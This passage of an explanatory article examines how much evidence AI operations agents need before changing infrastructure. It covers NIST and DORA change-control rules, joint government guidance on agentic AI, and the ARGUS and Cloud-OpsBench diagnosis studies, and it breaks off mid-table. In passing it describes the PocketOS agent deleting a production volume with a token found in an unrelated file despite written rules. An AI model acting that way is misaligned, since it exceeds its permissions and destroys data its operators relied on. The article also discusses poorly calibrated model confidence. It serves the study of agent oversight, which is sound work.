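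Experience in medicine supports the objection. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to determine the threshold, despite several attempts to measure it. Djulbegovic and colleagues write that clinicians have not used the model widely because its thresholds differ implausibly from the ones they apply in practice. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2015) attributes part of the gap to intuition and to the regret doctors expect to feel after a mistake.

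The best reply is that a team can estimate in advance how much time each class of change would gain or lose, and that rough estimates are often enough. At 70% certainty, the rollback is worth making whether a wrong one loses one minute or 60. The deletion, with its five-minute benefit, isn't worth making if a wrong one loses more than about 12 minutes, whether the true figure is 200 or 20,000. Precise numbers matter only for changes close to the threshold, and a team can send those to a person.

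Researchers have begun to build systems on this idea. *CATWAY* (2026) uses a table of costs to decide whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. If the options tie, the robot asks. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) simulates how a repair would affect dependent services and sends the repair to a person if confidence in a rollback is too low.

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to listing how much harm each infrastructure change could do. It scores 12 repair actions on blast radius (how widely the effects spread) and reversibility (how easily the action can be undone). Restarting a database and clearing a cache may both have a 70% chance of success, for example, but the restart scores 0.70 for blast radius and 0.25 for reversibility, while clearing the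 cache scores 0.10 and 0.98. The system rejects any action that exceeds a limit on spread, irreversibility or uncertainty, even if it is the most likely to work.

Dai and colleagues tested their system by injecting faults into a 41-service test application. Repairs that failed or made things worse fell from 18.3% with a plain runbook to 11.2% with the system, and the share of incidents resolved rose from 76.1% to 78.6%. The gain in resolved incidents is less impressive than it looks, because the system passed 36.5% of decisions to people and the incidents they resolved counted as successes, while the runbook passed on none. The comparison with other automated methods is fairer, since all of them were set to pass on about 34% of decisions. The system's failure rate was then 11.4%, which was lower than the 13.8–14.8% of the other methods but still above its own target of 10%.

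The list of actions is also fixed, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet handle changes with a variable part, such as which version to roll back to. This excludes the checkout rollback, whose harm depends on which version the agent restores and what has changed since. An estimate of harm set in advance can also go out of date, as the shop's runbook could.

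## Change-control rules in NIST guidance and EU law

Large organisations required evidence for infrastructure changes long before AI agents could propose any. Unlike the action threshold, which starts from a probability, their rules require a record, a test, an analysis of possible harm and somebody's approval, whether the engineer is 60% or 99% sure of the diagnosis. The best-documented examples are a US catalogue of security controls and an EU law for financial firms, and neither mentions AI agents in its rules on changes.

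### The NIST controls

US federal agencies choose safeguards for their computer systems from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Engineers usually call it SP 800-53. Two of its controls, CM-3 and CM-4, cover most of what happens between proposing a change and completing it.

Under CM-3, an organisation first decides which types of change to control. It then reviews each proposed change of those types, approves or rejects it, and records the decision. NIST mentions change advisory boards, which review proposals, but lets each organisation choose its approvers. CM-3(2), an addition to the control, requires the organisation to test, validate and document a change before finalising it. The test must not disrupt normal operations, and an organisation that can't test on the live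 system must use compensating safeguards.

CM-4 requires organizations to analyze a change's potential effects on security and privacy before making it. According to NIST's notes, skilled staff do this by reading design documents and operating procedures. Locking customers out would probably count as a security effect, since security in NIST's sense includes keeping systems available. But the analysis covers only the harm from making the change. CM-4 doesn't require a comparison with the harm from waiting, and the action threshold depends on that comparison.

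How much of this applies depends on the system. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)*, from the US programme that vets cloud services for government use, lists the controls for each class of service. Classes B, C and D need an impact analysis, but only C and D need the review and the testing. Only Class D needs a separate test environment and software that blocks a change until it is approved. None of the classes includes NIST's strictest option, which requires two qualified people to authorise a change.

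Software that blocks unapproved changes would have held up the PocketOS deletion, but a written approval policy would not.

### The EU rules for financial firms

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. Article 9 of DORA requires them to ensure that all changes to their systems are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". Management must also approve the change process itself. Article 8 also requires a risk assessment for each major change, except at the smallest firms.

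Article 17 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which supplements the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), requires a firm's procedures to cover the purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcome of every change. They must also include testing, a check against security requirements, and a fall-back procedure with somebody responsible for stopping the change or recovering from it. In *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, tells firms to test their rollback procedures as well.

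Article 17 also separates the function that approves a change from the functions that request and implement it. The European Commission wants to prevent conflicts of interest and have each change evaluated objectively. An agent that requests a rollback therefore can't approve it. On a strict reading, the rule also conflicts with a common arrangement in which the agent recommends a change and the on-call engineer both approves and makes it. Having software make the change after the engineer approves it would fit the rule better. The article refers to functions rather than people, so it's unclear whether a second agent could approve the change.

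Article 21 of the regulation also requires firms to limit shared accounts and to be able to identify who performed each action in their systems, so an agent would need its own account. At a European bank, the PocketOS agent would have broken these rules as soon as it used a token it had found in an unrelated file.

### Emergency changes

Neither set of rules requires an engineer to wait for a committee while a service is down. CM-3 contains no emergency procedure, although according to NIST's notes it covers "unscheduled" changes. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-128 SecCM-CHANGE-7*, a commercial paraphrase of a separate NIST guide, describes a faster process in which a change can go ahead before the review board approves it. The organisation must then document the change, analyse its security impact and have the board ratify it within a set time.

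Article 17 similarly allows emergency changes with "adequate safeguards", and lets a firm document, assess and approve them afterwards. It doesn't list testing or the fall-back procedure among the steps a firm can leave until then. It also doesn't define an emergency or specify who may declare one. This matters more with agents, because an operations agent's main job is answering alerts, and a company that let it declare its own emergencies would largely give up approving changes in advance.

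Approval after the fact suits a change like the checkout rollback, which in the earlier calculation would waste three minutes if it were wrong. It does not help with a permanent deletion, because the data will be gone before anyone reviews the decision. Neither set of rules limits its emergency route to reversible changes.

### The file for the checkout rollback

Suppose the online shop belonged to a bank that followed both sets of rules. To have its rollback approved in the ordinary way, the agent would have to put together roughly this file:

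| Item | Rule | Entry for the checkout rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | Article 17 | Restore the limit of 40 connections on 60 servers, to end the slowdown that began at 14:08 |
| Timeline and expected outcome | Article 17 | Start and finish times; slowest 1% of requests back to about half a second |
| Test result | CM-3(2), DORA Article 9 | A dry run of the old file, then a trial on one server |
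| Impact analysis | CM-4, DORA Article 9 | Up to 2,400 connections against the database's 2,000; a list of the services that share it |
| Fall-back | Article 17 | Reinstate the 14:00 file; the name of the engineer responsible |
| Approval | CM-3, Article 17 | A decision by someone who neither requested the change nor will make it |
| Verification | DORA Article 9 | Response times and failed logins after the change |

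The test and the impact analysis are not interchangeable. If the agent tried the old file on one server, checkout could open at most 630 connections instead of 600. That server would speed up, nobody would lose access, and the trial would pass. Checkout alone could exceed the database's limit once the agent had rolled back the 47th server, though other services might run short of connections sooner. The multiplication in the impact analysis shows the problem before the agent rolls back any server.

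The same rules would have applied to the engineer who pushed the new file at 14:00. If the engineer had recorded that the file was meant to keep checkout within the smaller database's limit, the agent could have read this when it looked up recent changes and known that the rollback would remove a precaution. Records that people keep for auditors may be some of the best evidence an agent can get, and are probably more useful than any form the agent completes itself.

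Most of the file concerns harm, the fourth claim in a recommendation. The test provides some evidence for the third claim, that the change will work, but almost nothing in the file shows that the 14:00 change caused the slowdown. NIST's notes list "justification" as a step in change control, and Article 17 requires a purpose, but neither specifies what evidence would be enough. If a stuck background job were the real cause, the agent could still submit a complete file for the wrong change.

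Elsewhere in the regulation, the Commission warns firms not to rely on logs alone when they look for anomalies, and requires them to also collect information from business staff and problem reports from users. That information would help establish whether checkout customers are really waiting. But these rules are for detecting incidents, and Article 17 doesn't make them a condition for approving a change.

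The file also has no place for the agent's 90% confidence estimate. None of these rules sets a minimum probability that a change will work or explains how much weight to give a model's stated confidence. This gap matters less with human engineers, because a manager who has worked with an engineer for years knows roughly what "I'm fairly sure" means from that person. An approver has no such experience with a newly installed agent, and could either treat its 90% as a reason to approve the change or disregard the figure.

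### Standard changes

Many restarts are too minor to justify the time it would take to prepare this file. IT service management, the discipline of running an organisation's computer services, therefore has a category called the standard change, which is a low-risk change with a documented procedure. Managers approve it once, in advance, and engineers can then make it whenever they need to, as long as they follow the procedure and log what they did. Restarting a web server that stores no data is a typical example.

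NIST's CM-3 control leaves room for a single approval to cover a whole class of changes, because each organisation decides which types of change need review. The EU rules are less clear because they require approval for "all changes" without specifying whether one approval can cover a class.

A standard change is the nearest existing model for letting an agent act without asking each time. The managers who approve it are independent of the agent and can estimate the possible harm in advance. The change also recurs, so the company can count how often it goes wrong, which it cannot do for a change that an agent has just invented. After 59 successful runs in a row under similar conditions, the company could be 95% confident that the procedure fails less than one time in 20.

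However, the approval covers only the procedure, not the decision to use it. Standing permission to restart a server is not evidence that a restart will fix the current fault. Companies usually rely on the engineer to judge whether it will, and to notice when something has changed since managers approved the procedure. With an agent, they would have to write down the conditions for using the procedure, preferably in a form that software can check.

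The shop could make the checkout rollback a standard change on the conditions that the database is still the one in use when managers approved the procedure and that the restored limits add up to fewer connections than it accepts. On the day of the incident, both conditions would have failed and the proposal would have gone to a person. Without these conditions, the agent would have had permission for a rollback that had become unsafe a few hours earlier.

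### Government guidance on agents

In May 2026, Australia's ASD's ACSC and five cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They warn that controls designed for people don't always work for agents, and tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is roughly what standard changes cover.

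They nevertheless include rules for riskier actions, presumably because they expect some organisations to go further than they advise. Several agents should agree on an action with moderate stakes, and a person should also approve any action with high stakes. According to TechInformed, the agencies also want human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. An agent's request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it. Unlike the emergency rules, these recommendations distinguish between reversible and irreversible changes.

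Since models often make the same errors, agreement between agents would be more convincing if each agent had to collect its own evidence, but the agencies don't ask for that.

They also warn against checking an agent's permissions only at startup, because an attacker can exploit an outdated permission. They propose checking again at every call. The same reasoning applies to standard changes, since a standing approval can go out of date even without an attacker.

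The ASD's ACSC guidance recommends that agents show where the key parts of an answer came from, and that organisations log each tool an agent uses and its result in readable form. The agencies explain that even an agent with access to tools may rely on what its model already knows, often without making this clear. If the agent claimed that checkout requests were waiting for a connection, it would have to link to the trace that shows this, which an approver could then open. However, a link to an old wiki page would also meet this recommendation.

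The agencies recommend that agents stop and refer the matter to a person "in uncertain scenarios", which is the closest they come to addressing confidence. They don't define uncertainty or specify who should judge it. If the agent judges it, the safeguard depends on the agent's own confidence. The same guidance gives good reason to doubt that confidence, because it notes that developers typically train models to produce answers that people rate highly, not to recognise questions beyond their knowledge. The checkout agent was 90% sure, so it would probably not have stopped.

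Later Australian advice on cyber defence does recommend that agents gain autonomy only as "confidence and assurance measures mature", according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. This appears to mean the organisation's confidence in the agent, which has to come from watching how it performs. The six agencies likewise recommend continuous evaluation to decide when to widen or reduce an agent's access, but they don't specify how good the results must be.

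## ARGUS: a fixed minimum of evidence for each type of alert

The six cyber security agencies want an agent to stop when it is uncertain, but they don't say how much evidence it needs to continue. ARGUS, a diagnosis agent from Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg, sets a fixed minimum for a few types of alert. Its software rejects a report until the agent has retrieved certain kinds of evidence, regardless of the model's confidence. In *ARGUS*, published in August, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) describe the system and its first test, at a company that chose to stay anonymous.

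### Investigating without the power to change anything

An investigation starts when the company's monitoring system posts an alert in a Slack channel. ARGUS, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, can then read the current state of the Kubernetes cluster (the group of machines that Kubernetes manages), metrics, logs, and the state of NATS, a system that passes messages between services. It reads this data through servers built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools. These servers hold read-only credentials, so none of them could carry out the request if the model tried to delete a storage volume, as the PocketOS agent did.

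Before the model makes any queries, ARGUS gives it up to three runbooks whose keywords match the alert, up to three similar past incidents, and notes on the affected subsystem. Where ARGUS finds no match, it writes "(none available)" in the prompt so that the model is less likely to invent something. The model then picks a query, reads the result, and either picks another or submits its report. For a problem with a pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs, ARGUS prompts the model to check Kubernetes' own record of events first and then the pod's logs. A cap on the number of queries keeps the investigation from running indefinitely.

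The prompt also requires the model to cite evidence for each factual claim in its report, list whatever it could not retrieve, and write "Unknown" instead of guessing at a missing fact. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (Henry, Pradhan and Popovic, 2026) gives an example of the mistake that such a rule should prevent. A model was analysing a recording of Wi-Fi traffic that stopped halfway through the four messages a device exchanges with a network to join it. Because the third message never appeared, the model concluded that the network had rejected the password, but the recording ended too early to show whether the device had connected.

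The same rule would have required the PocketOS agent to write "Unknown" next to the question of whether its volume held production data. But an agent can ignore a rule in a prompt, and the PocketOS agent already had written rules.

### What the gate requires

When the model submits a report, the sufficiency gate compares the evidence retrieved so far with a minimum set for that type of alert. This check doesn't depend on the model following its instructions.

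| Type of alert | Evidence required before the gate accepts a report |
|---|---|
| Pod or workload | State of the pod or deployment, plus at least one confirming signal from logs, metrics or events |
| CrashLoopBackOff (a container that keeps crashing and restarting) | State of the pod, plus the container's logs |
| Resource or storage | State of the affected object, plus at least one metric or log signal |

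Suppose a container keeps crashing. The model looks up the pod, finds 14 restarts, and submits a report that lists a lack of memory as the cause. The gate rejects the report and returns a message that the container's logs are missing from the evidence. If the logs show that the program couldn't find its configuration file, the model can correct the diagnosis and submit again.

Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, recommend a similar arrangement for the networks and servers at Argonne National Laboratory in the US. For recurring problems, they want the software to ensure that the required evidence is collected, while the agent decides what else to explore. They also warn that a successful tool call doesn't prove that the agent obtained the observation it needed. For example, an error log may be empty because the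 service is healthy or because the log collector has broken. They therefore recommend recording whether each query returned usable evidence, found nothing, lacked permission or failed.

Senja and colleagues describe the ARGUS gate as checking only whether the agent has retrieved each category of evidence. This is a weaker condition than evidence closure, which requires the agent to have collected every observation needed to justify its diagnosis. An investigation can also end without passing the gate, for example when the model has used up its queries. ARGUS records the reason in the report's "Evidence Coverage" section, which stays collapsed until an engineer opens it.

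A larger gap is that the gate requires no specific evidence for the recommended fix. In the slow checkout case, an agent could satisfy the gate with the state of the checkout's deployment and the log messages about connection timeouts. That evidence bears on whether something is wrong and what is causing it. The agent would not have to look up how many connections the database accepts, so a report recommending the unsafe rollback would pass.

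### A label that the model can't set

ARGUS also gives each report a confidence label, from "Very Low" to "Very High". In a prototype, the model rated its own confidence, but Senja and colleagues found those ratings poorly calibrated and inconsistent between runs of the same case. Similarly, the model in the Wi-Fi study reported a confidence of exactly 0.95 in 71% of cases, whether the case was easy or hard.

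The replacement is an evidence label, a rating that fixed rules compute from what the agent retrieved. The rating depends on what share of tool calls succeeded and how many of the three background sources (runbooks, past incidents and subsystem notes) contributed to the prompt.

| Share of tool calls that succeeded | Background sources that contributed | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, or no calls made | 0 | Very Low |
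| 0%, or no calls made | 1–3 | Low |
| Above 0% but below 60% | 0 | Low |
| Above 0% but below 60% | 1–3 | Medium |
| 60% or more, but below 100% | 0 | Medium |
| 60% or more, but below 100% | 1–3 | High |
| 100% | 0–1 | High |
| 100% | 2–3 | Very High |

The same record always produces the same label, an engineer can check the label by hand, and the model can't raise it by writing more confidently. But the label measures how well the retrieval went, not whether the evidence supports the diagnosis. If the checkout agent made six successful queries and found a matching runbook and a past incident, its report would be labelled "Very High". The shop's runbook would have helped to raise the label even though it had been out of date since that morning. Du and colleagues note that documentation explains what an observation may mean but doesn't establish the current state of the system.

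A score computed by rule may not predict correctness either. Henry and colleagues built one from three signals: whether the packets the model cited exist and support its verdict, whether repeated runs agree, and whether a second model agrees. They tested how well different scores separated right diagnoses from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's own confidence scored 0.57 on single diagnoses, and the computed score reached 0.55 on diagnoses chosen by majority vote. The computed score did poorly partly because repeated runs often agreed that nothing was wrong in recordings of real faults. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026), which appears to use the same 104 cases, reports a better result for a similar score, with accuracy rising steadily as the score rose. However, that score's weights were chosen by hand, so the result may not carry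 over to other systems.

### Ten injected faults

Senja and colleagues tested ARGUS by causing ten faults in a test cluster, one at a time. Before any run, they listed the kinds of evidence that an experienced engineer would consult for each fault. ARGUS made 82 tool calls, of which 75 succeeded. The other seven failed because of missing permissions or credentials: four were queries about a machine, two about the messaging system and one about storage. For eight faults, ARGUS retrieved every kind of evidence on the list. For the other two, it used other evidence in place of what was missing. For example, it used events and metrics to work out that a machine had stopped sending its regular signal.

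According to the paper, ARGUS named the correct root cause in all ten cases. Three of the cases are particularly good evidence that it was reading the telemetry and not guessing from the alert's name, because they had different causes but triggered the same alert, which warns that a service has fewer running copies than it should. The causes were an image version that did not exist (an image is the packaged program that a container runs), a health check that someone had set to always fail, and a command with a size suffix that its program didn't accept.

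Two raters also scored each report on whether it named the specific fault, whether evidence backed its claims, and whether an engineer could carry out the fix as written. An on-call engineer at the company settled their disagreements and reviewed the rest. The table shows the final scores. Its labels are calculated from the paper's rules and call counts, and the paper does not list them. All three background sources contributed in every case except case 9, where only the subsystem notes did.

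| Case | Successful calls | Label (calculated) | Specific cause | Evidence for claims | Usable fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. High error rate | 20 of 20 | Very High | Partly | Partly | No |
| 2. Missing copies: wrong image version | 2 of 2 | Very High | Fully | Fully | No |
| 3. Automatic scaling at its limit | 4 of 4 | Very High | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| 4. Failed scheduled job | 10 of 10 | Very High | Fully | Fully | Fully |
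| 5. Machine not ready | 7 of 11 | High | Fully | Partly | Fully |
| 6. Storage filling up | 7 of 8 | High | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| 7. Pod crashing repeatedly | 6 of 6 | Very High | Partly | Fully | Partly |
| 8. Missing copies: failing health check | 3 of 3 | Very High | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| 9. Message stores out of step | 11 of 13 | High | Fully | Partly | Fully |
| 10. Missing copies: invalid command | 5 of 5 | Very High | Fully | Fully | Fully |

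The claim of ten correct causes is somewhat overstated. In case 7, ARGUS identified the failing pod but missed that it depended on a separate configuration object, and its diagnosis received only a partial score. In case 1, ARGUS also received only a partial score for the specific cause.

The labels were worse at predicting whether a fix would be usable. The three cases whose fixes fell short (1, 2 and 7) were all labelled "Very High", while the three labelled "High" (5, 6 and 9) had fully usable fixes. The labels did somewhat better at measuring how well the evidence supported a report's claims, which is what they were designed to do. Two of the three "High" reports had incomplete evidence for their claims, compared with one of the seven "Very High" reports.

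### What went wrong in the three fixes

In case 2, ARGUS correctly found that the image version didn't exist. It then recommended a command that looks up images in Amazon's registry, although this image came from Docker Hub. ARGUS had made two calls, one for the deployment's specification and one for recent events, which is the minimum the gate requires for this type of alert. The specification names the image, and an image's name normally determines which registry it comes from, so ARGUS probably had the information it needed to avoid the mistake.

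ARGUS failed in a similar way in case 1, even though it made more queries. After 20 successful calls, it advised the engineer to check the connection to Vault, a store for passwords and keys, although nothing it had retrieved mentioned Vault. This check would not have addressed the real problems that its diagnosis had found in the application. In case 7, the commands it recommended wouldn't have worked unless someone first checked the configuration that the diagnosis had missed.

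The label can't detect such failures because it counts calls without checking how the model used the results. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analysed 5,000 investigations by diagnosis agents and found that failed investigations left decisive evidence unused more often than successful ones. A prototype designed to address these recurring failures improved the agents' accuracy in all 14 configurations tested, by between 3.5 and 35.1 percentage points.

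Counting evidence also ignores how much each item matters. In an experiment from *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026), a model saw two of the three paragraphs it needed to answer a question. It usually succeeded only if one of them contained the last step of the reasoning, but it was about equally confident whichever two it saw. In a medical case from the paper, an X-ray showed that a patient's bowel was obstructed, but only a biopsy could confirm which disease caused it. The database's connection limit matters as much to the checkout rollback as the biopsy did to the diagnosis, and ten more logs of slow requests would not replace it.

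An agent can even get a lower label because it tried an extra query. In case 6, ARGUS had already found the cause when the system denied it permission for an incidental query about storage. Without that query, ARGUS would have known just as much, but its label would have been "Very High" instead of "High". All ten labels depended only on whether a call failed, because enough background matched in every case where no call failed.

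### How much ten cases can show

These results show that an agent with read-only access can diagnose a varied set of faults. They also show that a report can pass the gate and receive the highest label while recommending a useless command. Ten cases are too few to measure how often either happens.

An agent that finds the right cause 74% of the time would still get all ten cases right about one time in 20. All three poor fixes were among the seven cases labeled "Very High", but that could easily be chance too. It would happen about 29% of the time if the labels were unrelated to the quality of the fixes. So the data don't show that a higher label means a worse fix, but they don't suggest it means a better one either.

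Senja and colleagues ran each case only once, although their prototype had shown that a model's confidence varies from run to run. They also don't report any test with the gate switched off or how many reports it rejected, so it is unclear whether the gate prevented several wrong diagnoses or the model would have collected the required evidence anyway.

The runbooks and past incidents in ARGUS's prompt also make its results harder to interpret. ARGUS had ten past incidents in its store, and at least one of them matched in nine of the ten cases. *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (2026) shows how much prompt content can affect scores on a small test set. Its system scored 0.91 out of 1 for identifying root causes on 23 cases, but 0.70 on 19 of them after its developers removed hints about specific scenarios from the prompt. A comparable test of ARGUS without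 its runbooks and past incidents would show how much it relies on live evidence.

### Trusted diagnoses and doubted fixes

The paper's main conclusion is that ARGUS finds faults more reliably than it recommends fixes. The master's thesis behind it, *An Agentic Framework for Real-Time Root Cause Analysis in Kubernetes*, describes the reliability of the diagnoses as "well ahead" of that of the fixes.

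The scores alone don't support such a strong statement. Eight reports fully met the standard for the specific cause, and seven fully met the standard for a usable fix. The stronger sign is that two fixes failed their standard outright, while no diagnosis did. The standard for fixes also required only that an engineer could carry out the instructions as written, and nobody ran the fixes to see whether they worked.

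Both raters originally gave full marks to the fixes in cases 1, 2 and 7. The on-call engineer, who had operational experience, noticed problems they had missed and lowered all three scores. A company could miss similar problems if it has a reviewer without that experience, or another model, approve an agent's recommendations based on the written report.

Interviews with six on-call engineers at the company provide better evidence of the gap. They had from about four to 18 years of experience, and one had joined the team only three months earlier. All six used the diagnosis to form their first idea of what was wrong but questioned the recommended fixes. One would have completely trusted a report that left out the fixes, because "it would only be telling me what is happening, not what to do." The engineers estimated that ARGUS saved them 20 to 30 minutes on unfamiliar messaging problems but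 only two to five on routine ones. They may have judged the tool more kindly because their own organisation developed it, which would make their doubts about the fixes more credible.

A correct diagnosis makes a repair more likely to work, but the repair still has a substantial chance of failing. In *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark, agents diagnose and repair faults in a live test system. Their repairs worked 68–89% of the time after a correct diagnosis, depending on the agent and on whether there were unrelated disturbances, and 22–62% of the time after a wrong one.

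One agent in the benchmark repaired more faults (78.5%) than it correctly diagnosed (61.5%). Unlike ARGUS, it could try a change, check whether the failure continued and try something else. ARGUS has to recommend a fix without seeing its effect. Some of the weakness in its recommendations may therefore come from its read-only design, which also makes it safe to run.

Senja and colleagues conclude that the ability to propose commands should be a separate function that a company authorises explicitly. Du and colleagues similarly want the diagnosis, the proposed change, its execution and the confirmed recovery recorded separately. The engineers described a gradual route to more autonomy, but none of them proposed full autonomy. The route starts with a list of permitted commands and continues with changes that can only restrict access, with a person approving each change before it runs.

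Engineers can use a diagnosis without a fix only if they can check it quickly. ARGUS labels each item of evidence with its source: the alert, a runbook, a past incident, the notes or a live query. The source matters because outsiders can influence what appears in a log, for instance through the text of a request that a service records. In a focus group from *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), practitioners repeatedly named the evidence section as one of the most valuable parts of AI-written reports because it helped them find the relevant logs before accepting or rejecting the proposed cause.

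### Lowering a label but never raising it

Two of the engineers found the evidence label useful, while three either ignored it under stress or considered it harmful. The most serious concern was that a high label shown too early could steer a team towards the wrong cause. Senja and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to some engineers reading the label as the chance that the diagnosis is right, when it actually rates the evidence. This is a natural mistake because the label is called "confidence".

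Several engineers proposed letting ARGUS lower a label when evidence is missing but never raise it above what the evidence supports. This makes sense when a wrong change would do more harm than a few minutes of extra checking. Under the same rule, the model might also lower a label because of its own doubts, but it could not raise one because it was confident.

The proposal's benefit depends on what counts as missing evidence. If only failed calls count, it would change nothing in the ten test cases. Cases 5, 6 and 9 would keep their lower labels, and the three with poor fixes would stay at "Very High". It also would not have helped in a real incident that one engineer described. ARGUS correctly reported that a job had failed because the system could not fetch an image, but the underlying cause was that an automatic clean-up policy in Amazon's registry had deleted the image. ARGUS had no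 connection to Amazon's cloud, so it made no call that could fail, and its report did not show that evidence was missing.

The rule would work better if ARGUS based the required evidence on what each recommendation assumes. A command that searches Amazon's registry assumes that the image is there, and advice about Vault assumes that Vault is involved in the application's problem. If the agent has observed nothing that supports an assumption, the fix should get a low label, even if every call succeeded and the diagnosis deserves a high one. The checkout rollback would get a low label until the agent had looked up the database's connection limit.

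Even then, someone would have to count how often reports with each label turn out to be right before a company could treat the label as a probability and compare it with an action threshold. In the ten test cases, only four of the seven "Very High" reports came with a fully usable fix.

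## Cloud-OpsBench: correct diagnoses without complete evidence

The ARGUS gate checks which kinds of evidence an agent has retrieved, but not what that evidence contains. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) set a more demanding standard in *Cloud-OpsBench*. For each of 754 faults, they list the specific facts an agent must observe to justify the right diagnosis. An investigation reaches evidence closure when the agent has found enough of these facts. They tested eleven language models and scored the diagnosis and the evidence separately. GPT-5 named the right cause in about two-thirds of cases, but nearly half of those correct diagnoses lacked at least one required fact.

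### Replaying the same fault for every agent

The faults come from two test applications on Kubernetes. OnlineBoutique is a web shop made up of 11 small services, and TrainTicket is a booking system with 41. Wang and colleagues broke them in 57 ways, from a wrong database password to a delay hidden in the code. They confirmed each fault on the running system, because Kubernetes can work around damage. For example, marking one machine as off-limits has no effect if a pod can start on another. They dropped 46 of the 800 planned faults because these never produced a stable symptom that an agent could diagnose.

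Cloud-OpsBench saves the output of 12 read-only diagnostic tools, run on the broken system after the fault is confirmed. The tools list pods, read logs and source code, show configuration files and test connections. On average, there are 599 saved responses per OnlineBoutique case and 1,708 per TrainTicket case. An agent under test queries this recording, choosing which tool to use and which component to inspect. Two agents that make the same query get the same answer. On a live system, the same fault can be more severe in one run than in the next, so one agent might score better only because it had an easier run.

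The agent starts with a short description of the failure and a list of the permitted components and fault types. It submits one component and one fault type, and the diagnosis is correct only if both are right. Choosing from a list makes a lucky guess more likely than in a real incident. The agent can answer at any time without submitting evidence, because Wang and colleagues calculate the closure score afterwards.

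### The facts that close a case

In Kubernetes, a Service gives a group of pods a single address. It forwards requests only to pods that have every label listed in its selector. In one OnlineBoutique case, the currency service's selector requires the labels "app=currencyservice" and "env=production", but the pods lack the second one. Requests to the service fail because no pods match the selector.

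The case has four milestones, the benchmark's term for facts to establish:

- M1: The Service has no endpoints, meaning no pods that it can forward requests to.
- M2: The selector requires both labels.
- M3: The pods lack the label "env=production".
- M4: The application's configuration file shows both the selector and the pods' labels.

A completion formula specifies which combinations of evidence are enough. In this case, the formula is M1 and [M4 or (M2 and M3)]. The agent must see the symptom (M1) and then compare the selector with the labels, either in one file (M4) or through separate queries (M2 and M3).

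An agent can also reach most milestones in several ways. For M3, it could list the pods with their labels, look up one pod, or look up the deployment that creates them. The average case has three milestones, each with about three accepted sets of observations, so an agent doesn't have to follow a particular sequence of commands.

Coverage measures how much of the formula an investigation completes. It averages the scores of parts joined by "and" and takes the best score among parts joined by "or". Suppose two agents submit the right diagnosis. The first checks the endpoints, the selector and the pods' labels, which establishes M1, M2 and M3, so its coverage and closure scores are both 1. The second stops after reading the selector. It has M1 in full and half of the pair M2 and M3, so its coverage is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Its closure score is 0 because closure requires completing the whole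 formula. Extra queries don't lower either score.

The missing fact matters because the second agent's observations also fit another fault. If the pods had both labels but were failing their health checks, the agent could have seen the same selector and the same missing endpoints. To confirm a mismatch, the agent had to compare the selector with the pods' labels.

Two people with experience running Kubernetes reviewed every formula, and a senior engineer settled their disagreements. This led to changes in 9.4% of the formulas.

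### Accuracy beside closure

The table shows seven of the eleven models, all running in the same simple loop with at most 20 steps. The figures are percentages of all cases, and the "closed" columns include investigations that ended in a wrong diagnosis.

| Model | OnlineBoutique: correct | OnlineBoutique: closed | TrainTicket: correct | TrainTicket: closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68 | 39 | 68 | 40 |
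| GLM-5.1 | 78 | 65 | 53 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73 | 57 | 63 | 51 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72 | 64 | 56 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67 | 62 | 58 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66 | 64 | 62 | 15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42 | 55 | 25 | 39 |

GPT-5 made a correct diagnosis without complete evidence in 33.1% of OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4% of TrainTicket cases. It rarely had complete evidence but made a wrong diagnosis (3.9% and 1.5%). The much weaker Qwen3-14B more often made a wrong diagnosis with complete evidence (21.7% and 18.1%) than a correct diagnosis without it (9.2% and 3.9%).

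On OnlineBoutique, GPT-5 took only 5.6 steps on average and almost never repeated a query, while GLM-5.1 took 7.8 steps and closed far more cases. GPT-5's average coverage was 0.70, which suggests that it often stopped about one fact short. Long investigations can also be incomplete. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model in the test, took nearly 16 steps but closed only 19% of cases, because 45% of its queries repeated earlier ones.

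There are now newer models than GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer versions of GLM and DeepSeek, so the accuracy figures are probably too low for today's agents. The gap between accuracy and closure may not have narrowed, though, because the more accurate models didn't reliably collect more evidence. On OnlineBoutique, GPT-5 was 26 points more accurate than Qwen3-14B, but its closure rate was 16 points lower.

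Results also depend heavily on the type of fault. Wang and colleagues rated each category of fault for difficulty before testing any model. Easy faults often leave a direct clue, such as an event reporting that an image can't be downloaded. Medium faults require evidence from several components, and the currency service's selector is one of these. Hard faults are slowdowns and code defects with similar symptoms. GPT-5's results, in percent, were:

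| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
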